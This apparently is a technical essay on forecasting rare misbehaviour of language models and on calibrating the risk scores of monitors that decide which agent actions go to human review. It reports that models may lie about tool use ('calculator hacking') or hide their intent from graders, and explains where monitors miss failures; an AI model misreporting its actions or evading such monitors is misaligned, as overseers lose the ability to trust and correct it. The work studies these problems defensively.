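OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a new model will misbehave, without assuming a shape for the tail of a distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tool use, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

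The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other uses the previous model's rates unchanged.

Replay did best when rates changed a lot. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison with Challenging Prompts was possible, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

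The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, the published rates for the 20 categories give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

In the main preregistered test, replay did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. These forecasts did not strictly precede the release. The researchers registered a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at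 the outcomes.

Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better estimate.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same, any sizeable difference from the real rate must have come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one serving real users, and have since corrected it.

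Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, a judge model picked which of two sessions was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

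Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as real use or as an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional evaluations.

Replay can count only failures that occur in the sample. The researchers calculated a detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new kinds. A kind that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average. It has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so the chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is at most 5%. The audit found no new kind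 of misbehaviour, but this result is little evidence about kinds rarer than 1 in 35,000.

OpenAI puts the lowest measurable failure rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an agent that takes a million actions a day could fail five times a day.

### Steering tests towards failures

Testers can see more failures by choosing inputs that are likely to cause them and then correcting for the choice, as with the half-irreversible test suite described earlier. The general method is importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x in use and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

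failure rate = average, over the test inputs, of F(x) · p(x)/q(x)

In that test suite, each failure among the irreversible actions has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The method is unbiased as long as the test gives some probability to every input that can fail. Its precision depends on knowing where failures are likely.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on very small language models, with strings of randomly and independently chosen tokens as inputs. The rare event was that the model's most likely next token was one particular token. They found the true probabilities, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

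To compare the methods they needed a suitable measure of error. Squared error would treat 10⁻¹⁰ as an excellent estimate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They used a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

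Importance sampling did best, but it has to find some inputs that cause the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, searches often find no such inputs, and the estimate is then zero. An estimate of zero could mean that the model never fails or that the search was too weak.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that can estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. It records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into over four billion synthetic ones. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. The parts are not fully independent, and the 2026 paper finds that the remaining dependence mostly leads to overestimates for rare events. Wu and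 Hilton still consider this line of work promising because for some systems no search could succeed. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of a cryptographic hash function, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to ordinary mistakes. They took school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into variables, and produced about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The cross-entropy method learns such patterns by repeatedly sampling problems, each time sampling more from the values that caused failures.

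In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. Most savings were far smaller, and the method saved almost nothing on a problem that one model got wrong 2.6% of the time, where the errors were more spread out. It also distinguished between models that ordinary benchmarks would rate as equally good. On one problem, one model's error rate was 0.025% and another's was 0.061%. These are error rates for the majority answer over many attempts, and the method may work less well on single answers, whose errors are more random. When a model made no errors in a million samples, Kim and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the error rate, as in failure-free testing.

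Angell and colleagues steered the model's replies rather than its queries. They added a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely, sampled from this altered model, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, which is 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. Developers with access to the model's weights can use this method to estimate the elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' forecasts with fewer samples.

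The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. (They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies, which is too few to confirm a probability as low as 1 in a million.) An estimate from one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a request, but estimates for 30% of the reworded requests gave good forecasts of the highest risk among the other 70%.

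Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also keep the prompt fixed, and use methods from statistical physics. Their program repeatedly rewrites the end of a text, accepts or rejects each change so as to favour extreme results, and then reweights the collected texts. They demonstrated it by estimating how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read.

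### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures step by step using subset simulation, a method engineers developed to estimate small failure probabilities. Its system, RareTrap, needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

Let F be the event that a reply is at least 20,000 tokens long, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the events that it passes a series of rising lower thresholds. A reply that passes one threshold has passed all the lower ones, and therefore

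P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among the cases in which F₁ occurs. Every factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample.

RareTrap first tries 1,000 random prompts and sets the first threshold so that a tenth of the replies pass it. It keeps the prompts behind those replies and makes small random changes to them, rejecting any change that takes the reply back below the threshold, until it has a new set of 1,000. It then raises the threshold in the same way, and stops when at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target. After m − 1 intermediate thresholds, the estimate is

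0.1^(m−1) × (share of the last set that reaches the target)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. The reported result implies that 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, whereas 3,700 independent random prompts would have produced about one reply of that length, too few for a usable estimate.

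GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 76 prompts. For the eight openly available models in the main experiment, tested on prompts generated in the same way, the probability of reaching that length ranged from 0.4% to 100%. In four cases, Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap's average over five runs with an estimate from direct sampling, and the two agreed within statistical uncertainty. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. They note that ties, such as several replies of the same length, can bias the result.

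These probabilities are specific to the prompts RareTrap generates. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Nothing in this procedure makes the string resemble a user's message, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts and therefore the estimate. One Nvidia model produced an overlong reply to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, and to 0.93% when a small Qwen model was the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

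The method also needs a measure of severity that increases as the model gets closer to failure. Output length is ideal, because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a good starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. If the failure is an agent deleting a backup, the record may show only whether the deletion happened, with no intermediate levels to guide the search. Testers would then need a graded warning sign, and if it did not increase before real failures, it would lead the search in the wrong direction.

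### Which inputs, and who judges

All these studies report small probabilities of something going wrong, but the inputs and the definitions of failure differ:

| Study | Inputs | What counts as the event |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries or system prompts written by a model | A set sentence, a keyword or a misaligned choice |
| Williams and colleagues | Recent ChatGPT conversations, mostly with an older model | A grader model flags the reply |
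| Wu and Hilton | Random, independent tokens | One particular next token |
| Kim and colleagues | Every version of a mathematics problem, equally weighted | The majority answer is wrong |
| Angell and colleagues | One fixed query at a time | A judge model finds the reply harmful or misaligned |
| Dorman and colleagues | One fixed prompt | An extreme score for readability or likelihood |
| Eshra and colleagues | Random strings from a surrogate's vocabulary | The reply is too long or too repetitive |

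Only Williams and colleagues' figures approximate a failure rate in the sense of an average over an operational profile. They cover only a filtered part of ChatGPT traffic, which excludes business customers, file attachments and users who had opted out of sharing their data. The choice of conversations matters less than one might expect, since replacing recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

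The other estimates could become failure rates if somebody supplied the missing weights. Kim and colleagues' method, for example, works for any distribution over the versions of a problem, provided the tester knows it. The units would still differ. Zhao treats the probability of a failure, the rate of an event and the expected severity as separate targets for an assessment. Jones and colleagues' worst-query risk is none of these, since it describes the riskiest single query in a deployment. Ranking models by estimates of different quantities would therefore be meaningless.

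The judge affects the result as much as the inputs do. If a grader has a miss rate m and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, the rate that it reports is

(1 − m) · p + f · (1 − p)

When failures are rare, a grader's false positives can far outnumber the real failures it finds. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is a failure, and a grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 good replies. It will report about 11 failures per 100,000 replies, and about ten of them will be false.

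When graders miss nearly every case of some kind of failure, the problem is harder to discover because comparing forecasts with later traffic does not reveal it. Williams and colleagues use the same graders before and after release, so if the graders never recognise a behaviour, the forecast and the measured rate will both be close to zero, and the forecast will look accurate. Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and the researchers warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could do harm that the judge does not detect.

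Steered methods depend on the judge both to guide the search and to count the results. RareTrap looks for long replies, so it would miss a short, fluent and dangerous one. A keyword search can miss instructions that use other words, and can count a refusal that mentions the keyword. Extrapolation carries these errors over to larger numbers of queries, because a dangerous query that the judge gives an elicitation probability of zero will not be among the ten that determine the line.

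## What a risk score for one decision means

Suppose a monitor assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent's next action, deleting a particular backup, is a mistake. The agent deletes the backup once, and the outcome doesn't show whether 1 in 1,000 was the right number, whether or not the deletion was a mistake.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. Weather records would look the same in both worlds, so a forecaster could not work out which one was real, even with unlimited data.

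A developer can partly get round this with a language model by giving it the same prompt 10,000 times and counting the failures. This measures the effect of randomness in the model's replies. But whether the deletion is a mistake may also depend on facts outside the prompt, such as whether another copy of the data exists, and those facts stay the same in every run.

### One action, several failure rates

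The usual substitute is the frequency of failure in a reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out that any event belongs to many such classes, which give different probabilities. He called this the problem of the reference class.

Take the agent with a million actions a day, ten of which fail, all of them irreversible. After 100 days it is about to delete a backup for a long-standing customer. The last column of this invented record applies the earlier cost example, in which human review is worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 5,001 or more:

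| Reference class | Actions | Failures | Failure rate | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Irreversible actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Backup deletions | 40,000 | 200 | 1 in 200 | Yes |
| This customer's irreversible actions | 20,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| This customer's backup deletions | 300 | 0 | Somewhere below 1 in 100 | Unclear |

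Every rate in the table is correct, and the action belongs to all five classes. The narrowest class looks the most relevant, but it has too few cases to support a firm conclusion. Narrowing it further by time of day, backup size and the wording of the request would eventually leave only the action itself.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks the same question about Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. As the description of Sam became more detailed, the death rate among people who match it might approach a fixed value. Dawid calls this hypothetical limit the "deep" risk and sees little evidence that it exists. Evidence would be hard to gather because fewer people match Sam with each added detail. With enough detail about the molecules in the thumb and the coin, even a coin toss might become predictable, and its deep risk would then be 0 or 1.

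Looking for the one class that fits best doesn't help either. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. Someone could estimate his chance of failing from the rate at which he fails other exams, or from the rate at which other students fail statistics. Either rate is a reasonable answer for someone who knows nothing else, but how to combine the two is far from obvious. The agent's operator has the same problem with a careful customer (1 in 10,000) and a dangerous type of action (1 in 200).

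Alan Hájek, quoted in Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. He thought a general theory of the right reference class was unlikely to be found.

### Starting from the scores

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, taking the individual scores as given and asking which frequencies they must match. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated overall, as is a monitor that gives every action the same average score. But the forecasts are badly wrong for the odd-numbered days taken alone. Dawid's strictest test lets a checker pick out any subset of days, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days, using only information that the forecaster also had.

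If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test on every such subset, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. But a forecaster could change the scores for any finite number of cases and still pass, so the test never determines the score for one backup deletion. Also, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass whatever happens.

On this view, the right score depends on what the monitor can detect. A monitor that can detect only that an action is irreversible should score it at 1 in 1,000. A monitor that can also identify backup deletions should score those at 1 in 200 and other irreversible actions at 1 in 1,200. The second monitor's scores still average 1 in 1,000 across all irreversible actions, and neither monitor has made an error.

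Dawid concludes that nobody should judge forecasts by their closeness to objective individual risks, because "there are no such things!" A forecaster earns trust when past forecasts have matched the observed frequencies in suitable groups. Dawid adds that ignoring some of the available information can be sensible, because scores based on a few simple characteristics are easier to match to the data, although they distinguish less sharply between cases.

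### When two monitors disagree

Roth and colleagues prove that two monitors with similar records cannot give very different risk scores to a large number of the same actions unless somebody ignores evidence. The actions on which they disagree substantially form a reference class, and its observed failure rate will show that at least one monitor is wrong. This gives the operator evidence for choosing between the monitors, even if nobody can observe the true risk of a single action.

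Suppose monitor A gives a score of 2% on 10% of an agent's actions, and monitor B gives 0.2% on the same actions. In a fresh sample of 5,000 of these actions, A's scores predict 100 failures and B's predict 10. If 40 actions (0.8%) failed, A was too high by 1.2 percentage points and B was too low by 0.6. The Reconcile procedure corrects the larger error first, by subtracting 1.2 points from A's scores on these actions. It then compares the monitors again, finds they still differ by 0.6 points, and raises B's scores to match the data.

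Each correction improves the model's squared error, which is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The improvement has a simple form:

reduction in squared error = (share of cases corrected) × (size of correction)²

Correcting monitor A reduces its squared error by 0.1 × 0.012², or 0.0000144. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. In general, Reconcile handles cases where A's score is higher separately from cases where B's is higher, because the disagreements could otherwise cancel out. It stops when the models differ by more than a chosen amount ε on less than a chosen share α of cases.

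The two models then agree, and are more accurate than before, but Roth and colleagues don't guarantee that the answer they agree on is right. In the world where God has chosen the wet days, two forecasters who both say 50% have no disagreement to reconcile, even though the actual chance of rain on any given day is either 0% or 100%.

They also consider a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the reconciled models still disagree. They argue that such people are few enough for society to give each case to a panel of experts or to use the more favourable score. An operator could likewise send disputed actions to human review, but 1% of the agent's million daily actions is 10,000, which is also the number of irreversible ones. Two monitors could therefore agree on 99% of actions and still disagree about all the irreversible ones, which could do lasting harm. The operator would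 do better to run the reconciliation procedure on irreversible actions alone.

The amount of data needed does not depend on how complicated the models are, but it grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), so smaller values of α and ε require much more data. With both at 1%, that is 10 billion cases, before constants and logarithmic factors. The real requirement may be much lower, because the proof uses a general inequality that does not account for failures being rare. Testing for a single large disagreement like the one above takes only a few thousand cases.

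### The same score in different groups

Scores are often said to "mean the same thing" for everyone if they are calibrated within each group. Hu denies this, in an argument about fairness that applies to any risk score. Emily, a white woman aged 20, gets a score of 8 out of 10 from an algorithm that predicts some outcome. Hu supposes that each combination of race, age and sex has the same number of people with that score, and that they have the outcome at these rates:

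| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, because 80% of Black people and 80% of white people with a score of 8 have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age. But among people with a score of 8, the rate is 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Calibration by race and age gives no reason to prefer 80% to 67.5% or 70% as Emily's probability.

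Adding sex to the list of groups would fix this example, but not the underlying problem. For any algorithm that makes mistakes, somebody could gather the mistaken cases into one group, and the scores would be miscalibrated there, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. Hu also points out that anyone who claims to know the right reference class for each person could look up the failure rate in that class, and would not need group calibration to tell them what the score means.

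### Choosing where calibration matters

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem is not really a problem. On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method that selects some information about a situation and turns it into a number. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and people can choose one that is calibrated on the sets they care about. Dawid had asked whether Angelina Jolie was right to treat 87%, a figure for women with a certain gene mutation, as her own risk of breast cancer. Höltgen answers that she was, provided everyone understands that the number is a method's prediction and not a fact about her that doctors discovered.

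Höltgen says the scores should be calibrated on each set of decisions with the same stakes. If they are, the expected losses from all the decisions add up to the operator's actual total loss.

Suppose a wrongly deleted backup costs $50,000 and any other irreversible failure costs $500. On an average day, the agent deletes 400 backups and takes 9,600 other irreversible actions. A monitor that scores every one of these actions at 1 in 1,000 predicts 0.4 failed deletions and 9.6 other failures, costing $24,800. In fact, two deletions and eight other actions fail, costing $104,000. The monitor has predicted the right total number of failures but less than a quarter of their cost. Calibrating the score separately for deletions would correct the cost estimate.

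Hu asks what a score should make us believe about one individual, while Höltgen asks which scores help us plan for many decisions. Höltgen's answer can be enough for an operator with 400 deletions a day, but it is less reassuring to a customer whose only backup might be deleted.

Höltgen accepts that the approach is weaker when decisions are rare and the stakes are high. Someone who chooses a cancer treatment only once cannot expect the scores to be calibrated on that single decision. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to rely on the next score, but Höltgen suggests that it may be sensible to be more cautious than the expected loss implies. Much of AI safety concerns decisions of this kind, where a single failure could outweigh all the successes.

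### Calibration in many groups at once

Once an operator has decided which groups matter, the scores must be calibrated within each of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. Their motivating example is a bank that has little interest in a poor community and assigns everyone in it the same low probability of repaying a loan. The score is calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for the members who would repay.

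The definition starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A score is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every score value v,

| v − (average true risk of the cases in S with score v) | ≤ α

apart from a small share of cases in sets that are too small to check. The groups need not be people or have anything to do with legally protected traits. They can be all the cases that a certain kind of rule picks out, such as every combination of four features.

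The algorithm that produces such scores works by patching:

1. Start with any score, and sort the cases into narrow bands by score.
2. For each group and each band, compare the average score with the observed failure rate.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of the cases in that group and band by the difference.
4. Sort the cases into bands again and repeat, because a patch for one group can upset another. Stop when no group and band is out by more than the tolerance.

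Suppose an agent takes equal numbers of four kinds of action, and the monitor starts by scoring everything at 2%:

| Action | True failure rate | At the start | After patching by type of action | After patching by customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion for a new customer | 4% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Deletion for an established customer | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Payment for a new customer | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
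| Payment for an established customer | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The starting score of 2% is calibrated overall, but deletions fail 3% of the time and payments 1%, so the algorithm raises the score for deletions by one point and lowers the score for payments by one point. Among new customers, actions scored at 3% fail 4% of the time and those scored at 1% fail 2% of the time, so the algorithm raises both scores by a point. It lowers both scores by a point for established customers. The algorithm used only the groups "deletions", "payments", "new customers" and "established customers", but the final scores match the failure rate for each of the four combinations of action and customer type.

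Like Reconcile, which uses the same kind of correction, patching must end because every patch lowers the squared error. This also means that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it can start from any existing predictor and end with a squared error at most slightly higher. Because each patch depends on the results of earlier ones, the algorithm could end up fitting chance patterns in the sample. The researchers avoid this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can influence the result.

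Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone has specified. In a variant of the example, deletions for new customers and payments for established customers fail 4% of the time, and the other two kinds of action never fail. Deletions, payments, new customers and established customers then each have a 2% failure rate. A constant score of 2% is multicalibrated for these four groups, so the algorithm stops without adjusting it, even though no action has a 2% risk. For the scores to reflect the actual risks, the operator would also have to list combinations, such as deletions for new customers, as groups.

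Longer lists protect more cases but take more computing, because the general algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a much faster method that worked for every large collection of groups would also solve a learning problem that researchers believe is hard. Some groups cannot be listed in advance, such as requests that use a newly discovered way to trick an agent.

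### How many cases multicalibration needs

For years nobody knew how much data multicalibration requires. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the number grows as the permitted error shrinks. The paper measures the error by taking the gap between score and failure rate at each score value, weighting it by the share of all cases involved, and adding up the results for each group. The group with the largest total sets the error, ε. When the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the required number of cases is about ε⁻³, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs about ε⁻²:

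| Permitted error | Ordinary calibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 billion |

Ordinary calibration is easy to achieve because a forecaster can give every case the same score, which requires estimating only one average. This doesn't work when the scores must also be calibrated within each of many groups whose failure rates differ.

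The third power comes from a trade-off that *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes for forecasters who must score cases as they arrive. Suppose a forecaster knows the true risk of each of T cases and rounds it to one of m evenly spaced scores. Rounding adds an error of up to 1/m per case, or T/m in total. Each score covers about T/m cases, and by chance the number of failures among them differs from the expected number by about √(T/m). Over all m scores, these differences add up to about √(mT). Using more scores reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two are equal when m is the cube root of T, and the average error per case is then about 1/m. For a million cases, that means about 100 different scores and an average error of about 1%. Both papers prove that, for some collections of groups, no strategy does substantially better.

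For a small, fixed list of groups, the operator can avoid the third-power growth in the number of cases by estimating the failure rate separately for every combination of memberships. But ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations, which would require about 10 million cases at an error of 1%, compared with one million for multicalibration.

Predicting several linked quantities takes more cases than predicting one. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that predicting k linked quantities with error ε takes about ε^−(k+2) cases when k is at least 2. An operator who cares about severity might want a score to give both the loss that only the worst 1% of outcomes exceed and the average loss among those outcomes. Predicting both with an error of 1% would take about 100 million cases.

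These figures are less reassuring for safety than they look, because the error weights each group by its size. Irreversible actions make up 1% of the agent's total, so they can add at most 1 percentage point to the error. A guarantee based on a million cases could therefore hold no matter what scores the monitor gives irreversible actions. The remedy, again, is to collect a separate sample of those actions and calibrate on it.

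### Very low scores

Only 1 in 100,000 of the agent's actions fail, so a monitor that gave every action a score of zero would have a calibration error of just 1 in 100,000. A tolerance of one percentage point is a thousand times that failure rate, so meeting it means little. For low scores, it is more useful to ask whether the true rate could be several times higher than the score.

High risk scores are easier to check than low ones. If 1,000 actions each have a score of 10%, about 100 of them should fail, and 200 failures would show that the monitor's scores are too low. By the rule of three, checking a score of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If a person spends a minute on each case, that is 5,000 hours of work.

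The check also has to be repeated for each group. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the agent's actions, collecting 300,000 cases would take 300 days, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

This is a serious weakness because the actions with the lowest scores are the ones that run without review. Suppose the monitor gives 990,000 of the agent's daily actions a score of 1 in 100,000, but their true failure rate is 1 in 20,000. The operator expects about ten failures a day from these actions and gets about fifty. If the threshold for review is above that score, review will catch none of them. Good calibration among the high scores, where failures are common enough to count, is no evidence that the low scores are right.

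### Unequal miss rates

A score can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still catch most of the failures in one and few of those in the other. Here a monitor gives every action a score of either 10% or 1%, both scores are exactly right for deletions and for emails, and anything above 5% goes to a person:

| | Deletions | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a score of 10%, sent to review | 5,000 | 500 |
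| Actions with a score of 1%, allowed to run | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Failures among the reviewed actions | 500 | 50 |
| Failures among the others | 50 | 95 |
| Miss rate | 9% | 66% |

Emails fail less often than deletions, at 1.45% compared with 5.5%. Few emails get a high score, so most email failures come from the many emails with low scores. False alarms are also unequal, with 48% of sound deletions going to review but only 5% of sound emails.

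Hébert-Johnson and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that this kind of conflict is unavoidable except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. Outside those cases, if a score is calibrated in two groups with different failure rates, the average score for failures, for successes, or for both will differ between the groups.

Whether the difference is a fault depends on what the operator wants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wet city complains that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the mayor is asking for the impossible. To equalize the agent's miss rates, the operator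 would have to review emails with a 1% risk while letting deletions with the same risk run. If the failures are equally harmful, this wastes reviewers' time.

Unequal miss rates matter to anyone who relies on a single figure for the monitor. Its miss rate is 21% across both groups, but this will rise towards 66% if customers start to send more emails and delete less, even though every score is as accurate as before.

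### A bound for each region

Engineers at Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, have developed a practical compromise called the uncertainty wrapper. It wraps an existing model and gives each output an upper limit on the probability that the output is wrong. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies it to flow cytometry, a technique for measuring the properties of cells, so that users can decide how far to trust each result.

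*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of questions about each input, to sort inputs into regions with different error rates. For a camera, the questions might be about darkness or rain. The engineers then run the model on separate data that are representative of its intended use and were not used to build the tree, and count the errors in each region. A new input gets the upper confidence bound on the error rate for its region. The wrapper also accounts for the possibility that the input is outside the conditions the engineers built the system for.

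For regions in which the model made no errors, the bounds are:

| Error-free cases in the region | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.34% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) uses at least 200 cases per region and a confidence level of 99.9% for a model that recognises traffic signs. In a region of the minimum size, the lowest uncertainty the wrapper can report is therefore 3.4%, however good the model is there. This minimum is tolerable for a classifier with an accuracy of 91.7%, but far too high for an agent whose irreversible actions fail once in 1,000.

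The wrapper deals with the reference class problem by having engineers choose the classes in advance, much as Dawid recommended. Each bound still applies only to the average error rate in a region. A region with a true error rate of 0.15% could consist of 99% safe inputs and 1% that fail 15% of the time. Splitting the region might expose the dangerous inputs, but each part would have fewer test cases. At 95% confidence, 2,000 error-free cases give a bound of 0.15%, but dividing them equally among ten regions raises each region's bound to 1.5%. Almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary can also get very different bounds.

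With many regions, some bounds will probably be wrong. At 95% confidence, an operator with 20 regions should be prepared for one bad bound. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the operator can set each at 99.75%, which doubles the bound for 2,000 error-free cases to 0.3%. (Group-wise conformal methods also rely on a division into groups, but they produce sets of possible answers instead of probabilities.)

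An operator can use the cost of failure to calculate how much evidence each region needs. With the review threshold at 1 in 5,001, a region needs about 15,000 cases without a failure, at 95% confidence, before its actions can run without review. This customer's 300 successful backup deletions are far too few, so a person must review the next one.

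## Conformal prediction and the individual case

A risk score attaches a probability to one answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, fixes the error rate in advance and returns a set of possible answers, which tends to be larger when the model's prediction is less certain. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer.

Suppose a customer with 20 backups tells the agent to delete "the old backup". The agent's model gives each backup a probability of being the one the customer means. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a shortlist that contains the right backup at least 90% of the time. The agent can delete the backup if the shortlist has only one entry, and ask the customer otherwise.

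### From scores to a shortlist

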